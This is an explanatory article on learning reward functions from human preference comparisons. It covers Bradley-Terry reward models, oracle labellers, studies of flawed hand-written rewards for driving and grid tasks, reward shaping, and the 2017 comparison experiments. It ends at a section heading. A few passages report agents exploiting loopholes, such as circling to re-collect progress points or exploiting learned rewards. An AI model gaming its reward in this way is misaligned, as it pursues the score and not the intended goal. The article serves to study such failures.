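# Learning rewards from human preferences instead of writing them by hand, and the reliance on accurate oracle labels

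## What a reward function, a preference label and an oracle are

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for training a program to act well when nobody has managed to define good behaviour numerically. A teacher compares two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from hundreds or thousands of these choices to score behaviour in general, and the program then trains to get a high score. PbRL is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to tune chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found that the two names are used in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways, and chose RLHF as the wider term because it also covers feedback such as corrections and advice.

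In many of the experiments behind these methods, the teacher was an *oracle*, a program with access to the right answer. Xue, An and colleagues (2023) say in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* that the need for accurate oracle labels is what limits existing methods.

### Rewards and returns

When a robot clears and wipes a kitchen table, the program controlling it is the agent. At each step, the agent receives a description of the state (the robot's joint angles, the positions of the cups, which patches of the table are still dirty) and chooses an action, in this case a set of motor commands. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each state and action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. The robot learns by trial and error, as a learning algorithm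 shifts the policy towards behaviour that brought higher returns.

Textbook definitions often add a discount, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 received after 100 steps counts as about 0.37. The discount makes little difference over clips of a second or two, so the formulas below leave it out.

There are two obvious ways to write a reward function by hand for the table task. A sparse reward gives one point when the table is empty and clean, and nothing otherwise. It is hard to misunderstand but nearly useless at the start of training. A robot that waves its arm at random will almost never clear a table, so every attempt scores zero and the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one attempt above another.

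A dense reward gives the robot points for progress, with a few for each centimetre the gripper moves towards a cup, more for lifting the cup, and more again for every patch of dirt that disappears. Almost every second of behaviour then earns something, so the robot can improve in small steps. But the robot earns points for things that usually accompany a clean table, not for the clean table itself. A robot that earns points for each patch it wipes off could score well by spilling coffee and wiping it up. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as the general risk of reward shaping, which turns a sparse success signal into a richer one that is easier to learn from but also easier to exploit.

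*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is unclear how to build a suitable reward. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, which don't directly include whether the table looks clean.

### Asking which clip is better

Most people who couldn't write a reward function can still watch two attempts at a task and say which was better. Two research groups, Riad Akrour's and Weiwei Cheng's, independently built learning methods on such comparisons in 2011. Akrour's group had swarms of robots in mind, where the designer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but not what reward each robot should get for its part.

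In a follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent demonstrated a complete attempt, an expert said whether it beat the best one so far, and the agent used the answer to choose the next policy to try. The learned score was a weighted sum of simple features of the attempt. A couple of dozen answers were enough on two small problems, a car that must get to the top of a hill and a simulated course of cancer treatment. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced complete attempts with pairs of short snippets that begin in the same state, arguing that snippets are easier for an expert to judge.

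The version with deep neural networks dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues got simulated robots and video-game players to learn from comparisons. Their procedure is still the standard one, and it is a loop:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores what happened.
2. A program cuts segments out of the stored behaviour and pairs them up. A segment is a short sequence of observations and actions, one to two seconds long in the 2017 work. The program may choose pairs at random, or it may favour pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
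3. The teacher watches each pair and answers that the first segment is better, that the second is, that they are equally good, or that the two do not allow a comparison. The recorded answer is the preference label. It takes the form (1, 0), (0, 1) or, for a tie, (0.5, 0.5), and pairs without a comparison drop out.
4. A learning algorithm refits the reward model, the neural network that stands in for the missing reward function, to all the labels collected so far.
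5. The agent trains on the reward model's numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, exactly as if the environment had supplied them, and the loop starts again.

In practice these steps run at the same time, so the agent never waits for an answer. A robot in training may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The method is practical because the teacher judges only a tiny sample of that experience and the reward model scores the rest.

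The teacher has to keep labelling as the robot's behaviour changes. Labels from the first hour cover only the flailing of an untrained robot and contain no information about whether to stack the plates or carry them singly. As a side effect of the repeated labelling, the reward keeps changing while the agent trains on it, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From labels to numbers

The teacher's label gives about one bit of information about two whole segments, but the agent needs a number for every step. The reward model therefore assigns a number to each step, and these numbers are added up over each segment to test how well the two sums predict the teacher's choice.

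The formula for that prediction comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the predicted return of segment $\sigma$, the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps. The probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

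As the right-hand form shows, the probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is one half when the returns are equal and rises towards 1 as the difference grows. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate who will win.

To fit the reward model, the algorithm needs a penalty for bad predictions. PbRL uses the cross-entropy loss. With a label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$, the loss on one pair is

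$$-\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1),$$

where log is the natural logarithm, and training adjusts the network to make the total over all pairs small. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the whole procedure appears as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a fair description for anyone who has met that technique in a statistics course.

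Suppose the reward model gives the first clip of the table-wiping robot a return of 2 and the second a return of 1. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 0.73. If the teacher preferred the first clip, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the teacher preferred the second, it is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. Other gaps between the two predicted returns give the following values.

| Gap in predicted return | Probability of preferring the higher clip | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
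|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The last column matters most where labels may be wrong. It shows that the more confident the reward model already is about a pair, the more a contradicting label adds to the loss. The gradient follows a similar pattern. At a gap of 1, a disagreeing label pushes the two returns together about 2.7 times as hard as an agreeing label pushes them apart, and at a gap of 5 the ratio is nearly 150. This helps when the label is right and the model is wrong, but when the label is a mistake, it changes the network more than a correct label would.

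The formula also doesn't fix the overall level of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes nothing when two segments have the same length, because both returns rise by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trained on them. Enough comparisons determine the reward up to that added constant, provided that the teacher behaves as the formula describes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves this for reward models of text. Its analysis also favours comparisons between items fairly close in reward, because when the gap is very wide, the outcome is almost certain and estimates of the gap's size become unstable.

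### The teacher that never errs

The standard test tasks for reinforcement learning, such as simulated walkers and robot arms, come with a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand. Researchers who test a PbRL method hide this ground-truth reward from the agent. They can then write a scripted teacher, a program that computes preference labels from the hidden reward. The oracle is the simplest scripted teacher. It adds up the ground-truth reward $r$ over each segment and always prefers the segment with the higher sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, give the rule as

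$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t) \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Read literally, the rule hands exact ties to the second segment. The oracle of Christiano and colleagues answers ties with "equally good" instead. (Some writers use the word more loosely. For Kaufmann and colleagues an oracle is whatever answers the agent's queries, human labellers included.)

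The oracle always labels the clip with the higher ground-truth return as preferred, however small the difference. If one clip has a return of 7.31 and the other 7.30, the first is labeled as preferred every time, and the label is the same if the returns are 7.31 and -40.

The reasons for using an oracle are largely practical. Its answers are instant and free, whereas human contractors in the 2017 work took three to five seconds per comparison. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries on a simulated four-legged walker and reported results over ten runs. At four seconds an answer, a person would need about 22 hours to label ten runs of that size, for one variant of one algorithm on one task. A benchmark with several algorithms, tasks and settings would need months of labelling, repeated after every change to the code.

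An oracle also makes the trained agent easier to score, because researchers can measure how much of the ground-truth reward it collects. Lee and colleagues divide that amount by what an agent collects when it trains on the ground-truth reward directly. A result of 1 means that the agent did just as well learning from comparisons. With a human teacher whose wishes nobody has written down, researchers can't calculate this score and have to watch videos and judge. An oracle also helps with diagnosis, because if an agent fails although every label was right, the labels can't be the cause.

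However, this way of testing is circular. A program computes the oracle's labels from a hand-written reward, which PbRL is meant to do without. The test therefore only works on tasks where somebody has already solved the problem that the method is for. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in passing that when no reward function exists to measure the agent against, one can only judge its behaviour by eye, and that this is when their approach would be useful in practice.

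The results are still useful despite the circularity. The agent never sees the hidden reward, so recovering it from comparisons is a real achievement, and it is good practice to test a method against a known answer. But such a test cannot establish how well the method works when the labels don't come from a simple formula. Adding errors to the scripted teacher only partly addresses this, since the errors are departures from the same formula. Xue and colleagues trained agents with a crowd of deliberately imperfect scripted annotators, but still computed every annotator's answers from the ground-truth reward because, as is usual in such work, this let them score the outcome.

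Researchers have used rules in place of human judges since the field began. The expert in the *APRIL* experiments was a rule that preferred whichever simulated patient ended the year with the smaller sum of tumour size and drug toxicity. Akrour and colleagues used it instead of a person "for the sake of reproducibility".

For the oracle to be of much use, the hidden reward usually also has to be dense, meaning that it gives credit for partial progress. With a sparse reward for the kitchen table, one point for a clean table and nothing before, almost any two clips of two seconds tie at zero. A person watching the same clips would see at once that the gripper is closing on a cup in one and stuck under the table in the other. Christiano and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in video games with sparse rewards, where ties were fairly common but never a large majority of the data. Lee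 and colleagues kept to dense rewards in their benchmark because sparse ones bring in separate difficulties such as exploration. The oracle is therefore most informative where an engineer has already done the extra work of writing a dense reward.

### A formula for a fallible teacher

The Bradley–Terry model describes a teacher who sometimes picks the worse clip, often when the difference in return is small and rarely when it is large. When the returns differ by 1, this teacher picks the clip with the lower return 27 times in 100, whereas an oracle never does. Lee and colleagues point out that anyone who fits a reward model in the usual way is assuming the fallible teacher, regardless of who supplied the labels.

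Errors of the kind the formula describes show how much better one clip is than the other. If a Bradley–Terry teacher compares the same two clips 100 times and prefers the first clip 73 times, the reward gap that best fits those answers is $\log(73/27)$, almost exactly 1. An oracle would prefer the first clip all 100 times, and no finite gap fits those answers best, because a larger gap always gives a smaller loss. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise observes that, for language models, a target probability of 1 is attainable only with an infinite difference in reward, and that the accurate target for a slight preference would be well below 1.

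*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out in general what each type of data can reveal, even in unlimited quantity. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal how much better one clip is than another. Noiseless comparisons reveal only which clip is better, not by how much. The order of many clips still restricts the relative sizes of the rewards somewhat, because a clip's return is the sum of its rewards. For example, if a clip in which the robot wipes off two patches and drops a cup loses to a clip in which nothing happens, then dropping the cup must subtract more reward than wiping off the two patches adds.

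In practice the gaps stay finite, for reasons that have little to do with the teacher. Training stops after a limited number of updates, a penalty on large weights limits how far the network's outputs can grow, and the same network has to fit thousands of pairs at once. Lee and colleagues also cap the reward model's output at each step, but the cap is loose. If outputs lie between minus 1 and 1 and segments last, say, 50 steps, the gap between two returns can still reach 100.

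Human teachers depart from the formula in the opposite direction, because a person can press the wrong key even on the easiest pair, whereas under Bradley–Terry the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap widens. The snippet model of Wilson and colleagues likewise allowed for expert errors mainly when the two snippets were hard to tell apart. Christiano and colleagues corrected for such slips, which an oracle doesn't make, by assuming that the person answers at random in 10% of cases. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. A label that contradicts the predicted preference at a gap of 5 then adds 2.88 to the loss instead of 5.01, and it never adds more than 3, however wide the gap.

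## Experts writing reward functions by hand

Learning rewards from comparisons is worth the effort only if people do a poor job of writing them by hand. Mistakes by experts are better evidence of this than mistakes by beginners, which are to be expected. Much of the evidence about experts comes from research on self-driving cars.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully stated its learning problem, meaning the reward function, the discount factor, the events that end a drive and the length of a time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for the missing details.

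Eight author teams also explained how they designed their reward functions, and all eight used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms such as speed, progress and collisions, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This removes the faults that show up in the trained car with the algorithm and roads the team used, but other faults can go unnoticed. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer tunes only a separate set of learning hints, or when watching the agent teaches the designer something new about what the task requires.

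They also propose eight sanity checks, some of which need no training at all. One of them is to take two drives that any sensible person would rank the same way and calculate the return of each. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that many research groups use, makes a good example. At each step it gives

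$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000},$$

where $\Delta d$ is the progress along the route in metres and $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in km/h. The penalties are for changes in the share of the car that is on the sidewalk ($\Delta s$), in the share that is in the other lane ($\Delta o$), and in collision damage ($\Delta c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues give it).

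Under this reward function, a car that crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a one-kilometre route gets 500 points for progress and 3 for speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being completely destroyed, which is the same number of points it gets for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Its total is about 501, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for nine of the ten papers, with assumptions about speed and route length where the papers gave none. Four of the results look like this:

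| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA benchmark, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Camera-based town driving, 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return, though one of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less. These rewards do discourage crashing to some extent, because a car that crashes halfway misses the points for the second half of the route. But a car that stops halfway misses them too. Under the same assumptions, a car that pulled over safely at the halfway point of the CARLA route would get 500, one point less than the car that crashed.

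The intersection reward passes this check, since waiting beats crashing, but it fails a stricter one about risk. It gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. If a share $p$ of the crossings succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving brings a higher return than waiting as soon as

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) > -1,$$

which is the case for any $p$ above 0.835. A car that crashes on one crossing in six therefore does about as well as a car that never sets off.

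The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash 2,000 times less often. To make the CARLA reward break even at those drivers' crash rate, a designer would have to raise its crash penalty from 0.00002 to about 2 million points.

Designers have a reason to avoid such a large crash penalty. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 2 million it would learn that staying parked is its best option, and it would never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the designer has to know the true value, and none of the nine rewards contained a penalty close to it.

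### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Errors in driving rewards may be unsurprising, since driving involves many goals at once. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a much easier exercise, using a task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, it moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry after any step on which it doesn't eat. On each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

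Writing a reward for this task means choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The reward that corresponds to the task's score is 0 for the two combinations that include hunger and 1 for the other two. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward.

Thirty people from four American research universities took part. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed an in-depth class on it. Eighteen were PhD students or postdocs, five were master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" covers a fairly wide range of experience. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a small bonus if the resulting agent scored among the top ten. The first twelve struggled with a six-by-six grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other eighteen a four-by-four grid.

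To find faulty rewards, Booth and colleagues used a planning method to calculate the best policy for each reward directly from the rules of the grid, so bad luck in training could not affect the result. They then checked whether that policy scored as well as the best policy for the plain score. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) described a different task from the one their writers intended.

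One participant submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], for which the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. If the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way, it gets 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, then 1 for each of perhaps ten steps of eating, and then −1 for each of the nine steps back, when it is hungry and thirsty again. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, while an agent that stays at the water for 28 steps gets about 8.4. Most trips go worse than this, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 39%.

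This participant had ranked the four situations from best to worst and given each a matching number, and 83% of the participants reasoned in a similar way. The ranking was sensible, but treating the reward as a grade for each situation was a mistake, because the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps and can collect a mediocre reward 200 times. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained aloud why a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty keeps the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that situation.

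### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Even a reward that describes the right task may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested this on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They trained ten agents on each using Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents scored. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank before the change barely predicted its rank afterward.

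A second test compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. The highest tau between any two algorithms was 0.25, and most values were close to zero. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] led to 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts with DDQN, but only 107 steps with A2C. Chance differences between training runs also push tau towards zero, but Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme comparisons with many more runs and the gaps remained. For two of the four algorithms, the plain score, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of all 107 rewards.

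They also looked for overfitting in the participants' choice of rewards. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is weaker evidence than the 53%, because "clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, which is only four more per attempt, and a dropped reward could reach that threshold with any of the three algorithms. Some differences were much larger, though. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

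This kind of overfitting also affects research that isn't about reward design. If a team tunes a reward until its own algorithm does well, then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the comparison favours the team's algorithm. Trial and error is the norm in reward design. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it for their most recent reward.

### What goes wrong in a written reward

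These cases involve different faults, which need different repairs. The simplest fault is leaving something out. The intersection reward has terms for time, collisions and arrival, so it doesn't penalize a car for braking violently, however uncomfortable that is for passengers. Adding a term can fix this, but it isn't always obvious what the term should measure. Knox and colleagues tried to write one for progress and began with the share of the route that the car completes. That measure gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although the researchers prefer the second.

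Other reward functions include every goal but give them the wrong weights. The CARLA reward contains a term for damage, and the hungry agent earned more for eating than for anything else. Weights are hard to choose because the goals come in different units, such as minutes, fines and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for preventing a death, which it valued at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

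The third fault is a loophole, a way to score that the designer didn't intend. Engineers often call this reward hacking, a term that Knox and colleagues find unfair to the agent, which is correctly maximising what somebody wrote. They cite a documented case from the racing game. Jaritz and colleagues, who published the work in 2018, rewarded the car with

$$r = v(\cos\alpha - d),$$

where $v$ is its speed along the track, $\alpha$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ its distance from the middle. The last term was there to help the car learn to stay on the road. But racing drivers go faster by using the whole width of the track in a bend, and a car that did this would lose reward for every bit of distance from the middle. The trained cars stuck to the centre, and Jaritz and colleagues named this as one reason why they didn't drive the best line. More drastic loopholes are common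 too, such as an agent that goes round in circles to collect the same points for progress again and again. (Agents can exploit learned rewards as well.)

Trial and error catches loopholes better than other faults in a reward function, because loopholes show up in the agent's behaviour. That may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. A wrong trade-off between crashing and staying parked is easier to miss, because people watching a car in training don't see how the reward function weighs the two.

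### Safe and unsafe hints

The term that kept the racing car in the middle of the track is an example of reward shaping, which means adding points for behaviour that usually leads to success. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving publications did this, for instance with penalties for changing lanes or bonuses for overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move over for a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. In the ten papers they studied closely, eight rewards were shaped, and none of the eight came with a clear division between the shaping and the actual goal. In Hungry-Thirsty, 97% of the participants added shaping although none was necessary.

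There is a safe way to do it, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives every state a number. The shaped reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem states that $r'$ and $r$ have the same optimal policies.

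The proof is short. On arriving in a state the agent gains that state's potential, and on leaving it the agent pays the same amount back, with discounts that match exactly. Over an endless run everything cancels except the potential of the very first state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't influence where it starts, so the hints shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

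For the robot that clears a table, the potential could rise by one point for every centimetre the gripper gets closer to a cup. If we ignore the discount, moving 10 centimetres closer earns 10 points and moving back loses 10, so waving the arm back and forth earns nothing overall. If the designer rewards the approach but forgets to subtract points for the retreat, the robot can earn 10 points per wave indefinitely.

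The theorem guarantees only that the hints preserve the optimal policies for the reward the designer wrote, even if that reward is wrong. Potential-based hints added to the CARLA reward would help a car learn to maximise that reward, including its trade-offs. A half-trained agent may still behave badly, and a badly chosen potential may slow learning. When attempts have an end, the potential of the final state remains in the total reward. The designer has to set it to zero, or the hints can change which policies are optimal.

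In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two behaviours only if both have the same distribution of starting states. The segments compared in preference-based learning usually start in different states, and they also end mid-action. Two ground-truth rewards with the same optimal policies can therefore produce different "correct" labels. Suppose a robot wipes off a patch of dirt in one clip, which earns 1 point, and moves its gripper 10 centimetres towards a cup in another, which earns nothing. An oracle labels the first clip as better. If a shaping potential then adds 0.2 points for each centimetre the gripper moves towards a cup, the second clip earns 2 points, and the oracle's label flips if the gripper got no closer to a cup in the first.

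### Helping the author

Despite these problems, written reward functions still have an advantage. Anyone can read one, argue about it and run the parked-car check on it in a few minutes, which is hardly possible with a neural network. An alternative to learning the reward is therefore to keep the written one and give its author better tools.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers test a reward in a few situations and revise it when it fails in a new one. Their program looks for the new situations in advance. It treats the weights that the designer wrote, $\tilde w$, as a clue to the weights $w^*$ that the designer would want if they had thought of everything. The clue takes the form of a probability,

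$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, i})\Big),$$

where $\xi_{\tilde w,i}$ is the behaviour that the written weights produce in test situation $i$, $R_{w^*}$ is its return under the intended weights, and $\beta$ stands for how careful the designer is. In words, designers tend to write weights that work well in the situations they have looked at. Elsewhere, many different intentions would fit the same written weights. The program picks the situation that would narrow these down the most and asks the designer to make the reward work there too.

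Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own university tried this on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. Over four rounds, the experts revised the weights of the reward's six terms, using new situations from the program, a random draw, or a ranking by difficulty (how close the obstacles were). He and Dragan then counted seven kinds of fault in new situations, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The rewards that the experts wrote with the program's help led to the fewest faults. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

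The result is encouraging but tentative, because there were so few experts and all came from one institution. The list of seven faults is also a small hand-written specification, and it has gaps. In several of the situations the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly missed a collision but committed none of the seven faults.

### Scoring a reward against somebody's preferences

Muslimani and colleagues took a different approach and gave the author a score. Somebody who knows the task ranks a few examples of behaviour, and a program calculates how far the written reward agrees. The score, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a form of Kendall's tau:

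$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders, $X_0$ is the number tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example that turns the risk check of Knox and colleagues into a number. A reward assigns 10 to a successful drive, 0 to a parked car and −50 to a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

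In their 2025 study, 11 practitioners worked on Hungry-Thirsty. In each round they saw two reward functions and a ranking of 12 attempts, and had to choose the reward that would train the better agent. With only this information, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% with an additional chart of the disagreements. They also found the work easier. They seemed to take less time too, but that difference could have been due to chance, and it excludes the time needed to produce the ranking.

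Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the task's own score, although they told participants that it came from a domain expert. The "expert" was an oracle in the sense used in the first section, so the result shows how much the coefficient helps when the judgements behind it contain no errors.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, dealt with this weakness. One author watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, and chose the better clip in each pair. Eleven other practitioners then set the reward's eight weights from scratch. All eleven could see the return of every clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other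 five.

The difference is large and just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. In the group without the coefficient, the standard error was 20 percentage points, the same as the mean. With five people, that is only possible if one wrote a reward that produced a landing almost every time and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. Those four failures are evidence that eight weights are hard to set by hand, and they are at least as striking as the benefit of the coefficient.

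### Leaving the writing to a language model

A language model can also write the reward function as program code. This saves some labour, and a model can try more candidates than a person would. But these tools generally have to train agents to find out whether a candidate is any good. Muslimani and colleagues said they left such tools out of their study because participants couldn't wait for the training to finish.

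Having a program write the reward function is still trial and error. Booth and colleagues found that a reward tuned on one algorithm can fail with another, and using a program doesn't remove that risk. Unless a formula for success already exists, a person still has to watch the trained agents and pick the best.

The other aids depend on the same kind of judgement. The parked-car check starts from two drives and a human verdict on which is better. He and Dragan's experts had to recognise bad driving when the program showed it to them, and the coefficient can't score anything without a ranking or a set of labelled pairs. A mistaken label in any of these misleads the person writing the reward, much as it would distort a reward model.

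Even with the coefficient, participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights 44 times on average, and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that people might as well leave the weights to a computer, and they fitted reward models directly to preference labels. In place of the cross-entropy loss they used a smooth version of the coefficient. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a gap $\Delta$ between the two predicted returns, the loss is

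$$1 - y\tanh(\alpha\Delta),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap. This loss can never exceed 2. With $\alpha = 1$ and a gap of 5, a contradicting label adds 2 where cross-entropy would add 5.01, and it has almost no pull on the network. That protects the model from mistaken labels, but it also makes the model slow to correct itself when it is confidently wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large $\alpha$, wrong labels don't change which reward is optimal, as long as each pair's label is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward in the model's range fits all the correct labels. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, their reward models did as well as or better than models trained with cross-entropy.

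## The 2017 experiment that replaced the reward with human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents from comparisons on much harder tasks than anyone had tried before. Akrour and colleagues had worked on tasks with four degrees of freedom and with features that a person had chosen in advance. The 2017 tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and video games that the agent saw only as images.

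In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on. The experiment largely answered that objection. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about 25 dollars.

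### Hiding the goal from the agent

The team used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the ground-truth reward from the agent. Other features of an environment can also reveal the goal, so the team removed those it could find. In the games, it covered the score with a black rectangle. In several robot tasks, an attempt normally ends when the robot falls over. Because this cuts off any further reward, the agent can learn to stay upright without any labels. The team let the attempts continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward, so the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

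The robot tasks also normally subtract points for large torques, the turning forces applied at the joints. Torque is invisible in a video, so the team removed this penalty. That made the comparison between people and the oracle fairer, but it also removed a part of the reward that people can't teach by watching clips. Anyone who cares about a real robot's energy use or motor wear would have to add such a term by hand or show the labeller a torque reading.

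Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in the clips. They also got a short guide to each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and height broke ties. Before labelling a game, they had to play it for five minutes.

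These guides are close to being reward functions in words. The contractors were mostly applying the researchers' idea of good behaviour, so the benchmark results show how well people can pass on a goal that someone else has already spelled out. They are weaker evidence about goals that nobody has been able to specify.

### Why short clips and why comparisons

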